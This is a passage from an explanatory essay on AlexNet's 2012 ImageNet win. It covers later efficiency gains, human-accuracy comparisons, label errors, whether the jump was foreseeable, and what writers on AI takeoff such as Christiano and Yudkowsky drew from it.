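Part of the difference comes from the level of accuracy. Better methods help less with an easy target, because an older system can reach it with a little more computation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and less than a month for 88%. But Hernandez and Brown checked a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet. The target may therefore matter little except near the top of the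 accuracy range.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. The researchers retrained small language models with and without various improvements. Multiplying the individual savings in computation gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that most of the gains since 2017 came from two changes that help large models much more than small ones. If vision networks behave similarly, the factor of 44 applies to networks of AlexNet's accuracy and is little guide to the gains in larger ones.

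*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses the 2022 estimate for vision, in which efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months.

### Did the winners pass human accuracy?

The 2015 winner had a lower error than the lowest recorded for a person, 5.1%, but that figure comes from one volunteer. The volunteer labeled 1,500 photographs at about one a minute, choosing from a list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. GoogLeNet's error on the same photographs was 6.8%.

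The human score comes from 1,500 photographs, so chance alone gives it a 95% range of about 4.0% to 6.2%, and ResNet's 3.57% is below that range. But two people might have done much better than one. On 204 photographs that both of the organisers' volunteers labelled, both were wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

GoogLeNet and the better volunteer also made different kinds of mistake. Of the volunteer's errors, 37% involved telling similar breeds or species apart, so the human score partly measures knowledge of breeds and species. Another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely had either problem, but it had more trouble with small or thin objects, which caused 21% of its errors, and with colour-filtered photographs.

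People without practice do much worse. AI Impacts had five people try the task with no time limit, and their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that median. By this rough measure, computers went from an unpractised person's level to a practised person's between 2012 and 2015.

### Did the gains hold up on new photographs?

Researchers tested thousands of designs on the same ImageNet photographs, so later systems might have become good at those particular pictures. To find out, Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same period on the photo site Flickr and had Mechanical Turk workers check them under the original instructions. They then ran old and new systems on both sets.

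| System | Top-1 accuracy, original images | Top-1 accuracy, new images |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, their own version | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet, the best on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every system scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. Later systems dropped slightly less than earlier ones, whereas they should have dropped more if they had overfitted more. Each extra point on the original images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the scores fell because the new photographs were a little harder. Keeping only the easiest new pictures almost restored the original scores.

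Proportional falls look smaller on the new images. From AlexNet to PNASNet, top-1 error fell by 61% on the original set and by 50% on the new one. From Fisher vectors to AlexNet, it fell by 33% and 26%. In logarithms, both improvements shrink by about a quarter, so the harder photographs don't change how AlexNet's advance compares with what came after it. (Recht and colleagues' weak Fisher vector system exaggerates AlexNet's lead on both sets, but that shouldn't affect the comparison between sets much.)

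### How much do wrong labels matter?

Wrong labels are a more serious problem for the latest gains, and they may be far more common than the organisers' estimate of 0.3%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 categories.

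The two figures differ partly because Volkov and colleagues applied a stricter standard. Their seven trained annotators revised category definitions and looked up similar species. They traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and found that it showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost identical. Other errors were more obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier".

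Errors like these can't explain AlexNet's win, since all the 2012 teams were scored against the same labels. They matter more when the winning error falls to 2 or 3%. If the test labels are about as bad as the validation labels, the 2017 winner's five guesses included the organisers' wrong label for at least a tenth of all the photographs. This can happen because a system can list both snakes and get credit for either. Still, some of the improvement from 2015 to 2017 may have come from predicting how the organisers' workers labelled pictures.

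Top-1 accuracy on the original labels, the figure researchers still report most often, no longer measures recognition well. By Volkov and colleagues' count, a program that always named the right object would score at most about 88%. Google's CoCa model reached 91.0% in 2022, which it could do only by matching many of the wrong labels. When Volkov and colleagues rescored existing systems against corrected labels, systems trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2 points, while general-purpose models that handle both text and images gained five or six. The ImageNet-trained systems probably gained less because they had already learned patterns in the dataset's labelling.

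The remaining mistakes also include an unusually high share of bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that at least 36% of the photographs in ImageNet-Hard, a collection that earlier systems failed to classify, have a wrong label. Any set of pictures chosen because good systems disagreed with their labels will include many that the systems classified correctly.

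## Could the result have been foreseen, and what does it say about sudden progress?

By the summer of 2012, anyone following neural network research had good reason to expect a convolutional network to beat the Fisher vector method on ImageNet photographs, though probably by a few percentage points rather than almost ten. Most vision researchers seem not to have expected it to win. The best-known evidence of their scepticism comes from people on the winning side writing years later, so it needs checking against what people wrote at the time.

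### What people expected before October 2012

In the prologue to their 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. They say the objection was that such a paper gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They also say most vision researchers thought a system had to be carefully designed by hand, and assumed that a network would never learn to classify objects in natural photographs from labeled examples alone. They date both the rejection and their own win to "four years ago", so the rejection probably happened around 2012.

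Papers from 2012 support only part of this account. Neural network researchers met resistance, but the field still accepted some of their work. In February, LeCun (2012) and colleagues published a method that used a convolutional network to label every pixel in a picture of a scene. This may be the rejected paper that Krizhevsky and colleagues mention without giving its title. The European Conference on Computer Vision, where the ImageNet organisers presented AlexNet's win that October, did accept work of this kind. *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2012), presented there, applied learned features to pedestrian detection and object classification, among other tasks.

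Researchers still dispute how far the field had turned away from convolutional networks. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton later wrote in *Nature* that mainstream vision and machine learning researchers had "largely forsaken" them until the 2012 contest. Jürgen Schmidhuber attacked this account in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He had helped design the network that won the 2011 traffic sign contest, so both sides had a stake in the history. The contest entries suggest that both were partly right. Convolutional networks were winning competitions on small images, but nobody entered one in the ImageNet contests of 2010 or 2011.

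The story of how the Toronto team came to enter also rests on later recollection. In 2011 Hinton began asking colleagues what it would take to convince them that neural networks were the future. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley who doubted it, suggested the PASCAL VOC competition. Hinton thought its dataset was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet. Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to train a network on ImageNet, and Hinton later credited Krizhevsky with making it work.

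Fei-Fei Li, who ran the contest, was losing confidence in it. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* draws on Li's memoir, in which she describes two years of "only incremental gains" and wonders whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms. Her account fits the small fall in the winning error from 2010 to 2011, but it leaves out how quickly Xerox was improving.

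### The announcement in Florence

The organisers gave the result no special place in the programme. According to the workshop slides by Deng and colleagues, the Oxford, Tokyo and Toronto teams each had 25 minutes. Toronto spoke last, at 17:05, and half an hour of discussion followed.

Later accounts are more dramatic. Li, who had a baby at home in California, had planned to skip the trip but flew to Florence after seeing the scores. She recalls that most of her colleagues thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Understanding AI describes a standing-room-only audience. It also repeats the journalist Cade Metz's report that LeCun stood up after Krizhevsky's talk and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

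LeCun was making much the same argument by the following June, when his slides listed object recognition among several fields in which learned features had "caused revolutions" and gave 2012 as the date for convolutional networks trained on labelled pictures (LeCun, 2013). But he had worked on these networks since the 1980s and was not a neutral judge. Others at the workshop doubted that the result would carry over to finding objects in PASCAL photographs, as Girshick and colleagues recorded a year later. The audience could see that AlexNet had won by a wide margin, but many were unsure how much that mattered outside the contest.

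### What could an informed observer have predicted?

The strongest clue came in July 2012, three months before the contest, when Hinton's group reported that a single network had a top-1 error of 42.4% on the 2010 test images, against 45.7% for Xerox's published system. The paper gave no top-5 error, but a reader could have estimated one. If the ratio of top-5 to top-1 error was the same as for Xerox's system, the network's top-5 error would have been about 24%. Extending a line through the top-1 and top-5 errors of NEC-UIUC and Xerox gives about 20%. Xerox's top-5 error was 25.7%, so the reader could have expected the network to win by two to six points, and by a little more if the team averaged several networks. In October, a single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0% on the same images.

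Results on small images gave a much wider range of predictions. In February 2012, convolutional networks cut the error on scanned Chinese characters by 35% and on CIFAR-10 by 39%. Cutting the 2011 winner's 25.8% by the same proportions gives 16.8% and 15.7%, on either side of AlexNet's 16.4%. But the first convolutional record on CIFAR-10, a year earlier, had cut the error by only 4%, which would have meant an ImageNet error of 24.7%. An observer had no good way to know which of these cuts to expect on ImageNet. Convolutional networks had also done less well on Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, which were closer to ImageNet in subject but had few training pictures per category.

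Trends in graphics cards were even less help. They showed how large a network somebody could train, but nobody knew how error on photographs depended on network size. The best available measurement was discouraging, because making a network four times as wide had cut its error on CIFAR-10 by only 0.7 points. To see why ImageNet might be different, an observer would have had to attribute that small gain to CIFAR-10's small training set. Cireşan and colleagues came close to this explanation in January 2011, when they wrote that such networks were the best image recognisers available when there was enough labelled data.

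That was a conditional judgement without a date or an error rate. Neither Krizhevsky and colleagues nor Understanding AI quotes anyone who predicted the 2012 score before the contest. Open Philanthropy (2016) collected predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, many of them from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those predictions don't show what vision researchers expected from the next ImageNet contest.

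The AlexNet team knew the method best, but the forecasts in its paper were only partly right about where later gains would come from. The team wrote that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Error did keep falling, but the contest's training set stayed the same size, and better methods accounted for more of the improvement than extra computation did. The team also expected training first on unlabelled pictures to help, but the next several winners learned from labelled ones.

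### Had hardware and data been lying unused?

One explanation for the size of the jump is that the necessary hardware and data had built up for years while hardly anyone used them. If researchers had been enlarging convolutional networks all along, the gains would have been spread over many contests instead of arriving together when one team used what was already available.

The people who supplied the data, software and neural network behind AlexNet were not working together. Li began ImageNet without neural networks in mind. In late 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its graphics cards for general calculation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking of tasks such as weather simulation. According to Understanding AI, CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network to recognise speech.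 Hinton later said that he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

The growth in network size also fits this explanation. LeCun's 1998 document reader had 60,000 weights, and AlexNet had about a thousand times as many. Steady growth between the two would have meant doubling about every 17 months. That is a little faster than the computation used to train notable systems grew before 2010, when it doubled every 21 months. By this rough measure, AlexNet was close to the size networks would have reached by 2012 if researchers had enlarged them steadily. It looked enormous partly because few people had tried networks of intermediate size.

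Even old designs improved when researchers ran them on new hardware. In 2010, an ordinary fully connected network, trained by backpropagation on a graphics card, set a record on the MNIST digits. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber takes this as a sign that using modern hardware had mattered more than new algorithms.

The dates fit less well. The table shows how long each ingredient had existed when the 2012 contest closed on 30 September.

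| Ingredient | First available | Time before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 23 years |
| Neural network on a graphics card | 2004 | 8 years |
| CUDA | Late 2006 | Almost 6 years |
| The contest's first photographs | 2010 | About 2 years |
| Convolutional network on GTX 580 cards | January 2011 | 20 months |
| Dropout | July 2012 | Under 3 months |

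The ImageNet photographs and a fast enough graphics card had been available together for less than two years, and Krizhevsky spent about one of those years adjusting the network, so there was little delay. Dropout had barely become available. The idea that the ingredients had long gone unused fits convolutional networks and programmable graphics cards well, but it fits the other ingredients poorly.

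The backlog explanation also fits poorly with progress after 2012. If AlexNet had only used up a backlog, improvement should have slowed afterward, but the winning error fell proportionally faster in 2014 and 2015 than in 2012. One team may not have been able to use up the backlog in a year, and GoogLeNet and ResNet may still have been exploiting hardware that vision researchers had ignored. In that case, the backlog explains faster progress over several years better than it explains a sudden jump.

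### Did it matter that so few teams were trying?

A second explanation is that few groups were training large neural networks on photographs, so one good entry could lower the record error rate substantially. When many groups pursue the same approach, one of them usually publishes a half-finished version first, and the record falls in smaller steps. The table compares the number of teams in each contest with the winner's lead, counting only entries trained on the provided data. The leads are calculated from unrounded scores.

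| Year | Teams | Teams using deep neural networks | Winner's lead | Lead as a share of the runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 0 | 5.4 points | 16% |
| 2011 | 4 | 0 | 5.2 points | 17% |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 | 9.8 points | 37% |
| 2013 | 18 | 16 | 1.2 points | 9% |
| 2014 | 22 | Most | 0.7 points | 9% |

The winner's lead was largest when only one team used the winning method, and it shrank as soon as others adopted it. The total number of teams seems to matter less, since the lead hardly changed when the field fell from 11 teams to four between 2010 and 2011. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only five contests and many other things changed after 2012.

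In 2012, experienced groups at Xerox, Oxford, Amsterdam and Tokyo were all working on image classification with the same photographs, but few researchers had combined a large convolutional network with a large set of photographs. A field can therefore have many researchers and still leave a promising method almost untouched, especially if reviewers discourage people from trying it.

The two explanations support each other. The hardware went unused because few people believed in the networks that needed it, and because so few did, nobody entered a weaker version of AlexNet in an earlier contest. The Toronto team had weaker versions, including one that trailed Xerox until the team added dropout, but never entered them. If it had entered a network in 2011, the record error rate might have fallen in two steps.

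### What writers on AI takeoff say about AlexNet

People who study the future of AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence to transforming the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the most important change could come with almost no economic warning.

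AI Impacts examined AlexNet in its search for past jumps and found no jump of more than ten years' progress. Its wider analysis concludes that jumps of that size are rare on measures people care about, and that one is unlikely with human-level AI unless that technology is unusual. The group finds the arguments that AI is unusual unconvincing so far, but does not rule them out. AlexNet therefore counts as evidence for gradual progress in this analysis, mainly because the group set its threshold at ten years.

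Christiano treats AlexNet as a real jump and thinks another of that size is unlikely. In a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, he named AlexNet and the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, as big wins by groups that were small relative to their field. He thought the transformer was a much smaller win than AlexNet and expected later wins to keep shrinking as the field grew.

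The transformer is also the main problem for that forecast. During the debate, Christiano checked the original results and found that the transformer had matched earlier translation systems with roughly 10 to 100 times less training computation, depending on the language. He said this surprised him and counted against his view. Machine translation in 2017 was a busier and richer field than ImageNet classification in 2012, so the field's growth had not prevented a large gain.

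Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, used AlexNet to argue that any particular milestone is disproportionately likely to fall in an unusually fast stretch, such as the move of neural networks onto GPUs, because more progress happens then. Most milestones still fall outside such stretches. The ImageNet results illustrate both points. Between 2010 and 2017 the winning error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, and 36% of that fall, in percentage points, came in 2012. If someone had picked a target error at random from that range, the chance that a team would first reach it in 2012 would have been about one in three, compared with one in seven if progress had been even. For a target picked at random on a log scale, the chance would have been only 18%.

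Yudkowsky built his case on other examples, including the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He argued that a new system can share nearly all its technology with earlier ones and still perform far better. He said one could list the precursors of AlphaGo's methods, but they would not form a smooth curve on a graph of playing strength. AlexNet fits this pattern quite well. Cireşan and colleagues had most of its ingredients in January 2011, but that year's ImageNet results gave no hint of the result AlexNet would achieve in 2012.

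For board games, Christiano answered that the trend existed but nobody was plotting it. Neural networks had been improving at Go for years while they were still worse than traditional programs, and people started paying attention only when the networks moved ahead. He expected Yudkowsky to object that one can't make up the trend in retrospect. For AlexNet, the scores of the Toronto team's earlier versions show at least part of the hidden trend. But those scores appeared only three months before the contest, so a forecaster using them would have had very little notice.

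In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) distinguishes the sudden appearance of human-level AI from an explosive growth in its abilities afterwards, two ideas that people often conflate. AlexNet is relevant only to the first. The fast improvement after 2012 came from people designing better networks and buying more hardware, and AlexNet itself played no part in designing its successors.

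### How soon did the jump matter outside the contest?

A sudden fall in benchmark error need not bring a sudden change in what people can do. Convolutional networks were already commercially useful more than fifteen years before AlexNet, on a task easy enough for small networks. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques, and Metz reports that one system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

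After the contest, technology companies moved quickly to hire the people involved. Google bought the three researchers' company within months for $44 million, according to Understanding AI. Facebook announced in December 2013 that LeCun would run its new AI laboratory. In a blog post that month, *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS*, Braun (2013) mentioned stories that deep learning now mostly powered Google's image search. This secondhand account is weak evidence about how Google's search worked, but it suggests that a major product was using such networks within about 14 months of the contest.

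Running a trained network took little computation, which helps to explain the speed of adoption. One prediction takes about 1.4 billion operations. If a GTX 580 graphics card managed a third of its rated speed, it could process about 370 photographs a second, or a billion in roughly a month. Averaging predictions over ten square crops of each photograph, as the Toronto team did, would take ten times as long, but a large company could divide the work among many cards. Google already had the photographs and the users, and search results don't have to be right every time.

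Wider use took longer. In 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and many other companies had widely deployed deep networks. Investors valued Nvidia at less than $10 billion in 2012 and more than $3 trillion in 2024, an average rise of about 60% a year. Understanding AI attributes the later figure mainly to demand for chips that train neural networks far larger than AlexNet. The 2012 result started that demand, but most of the rise in Nvidia's value came after a decade of further research and investment.

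Ajeya Cotra, who also took part in the 2021 debate, described Christiano's view similarly, comparing AlexNet to the Wright brothers' first flight, a weak prototype whose large effects came only after decades of work on aircraft. She added that Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not on measures that almost nobody is working on, such as the height flown before 1903. ImageNet error falls between these cases because several strong groups were competing to reduce it, but no large business yet depended on the outcome.

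Yudkowsky replied that AI could produce striking technical results before it had large economic effects. As a test, he and Christiano discussed whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before it raised world economic growth to a sustained 7% a year. Christiano put the chance at one in three. Yudkowsky thought there was a 40% to 65% chance of a proof before AI ended the world, and doubted that AI would speed up growth that much by then.
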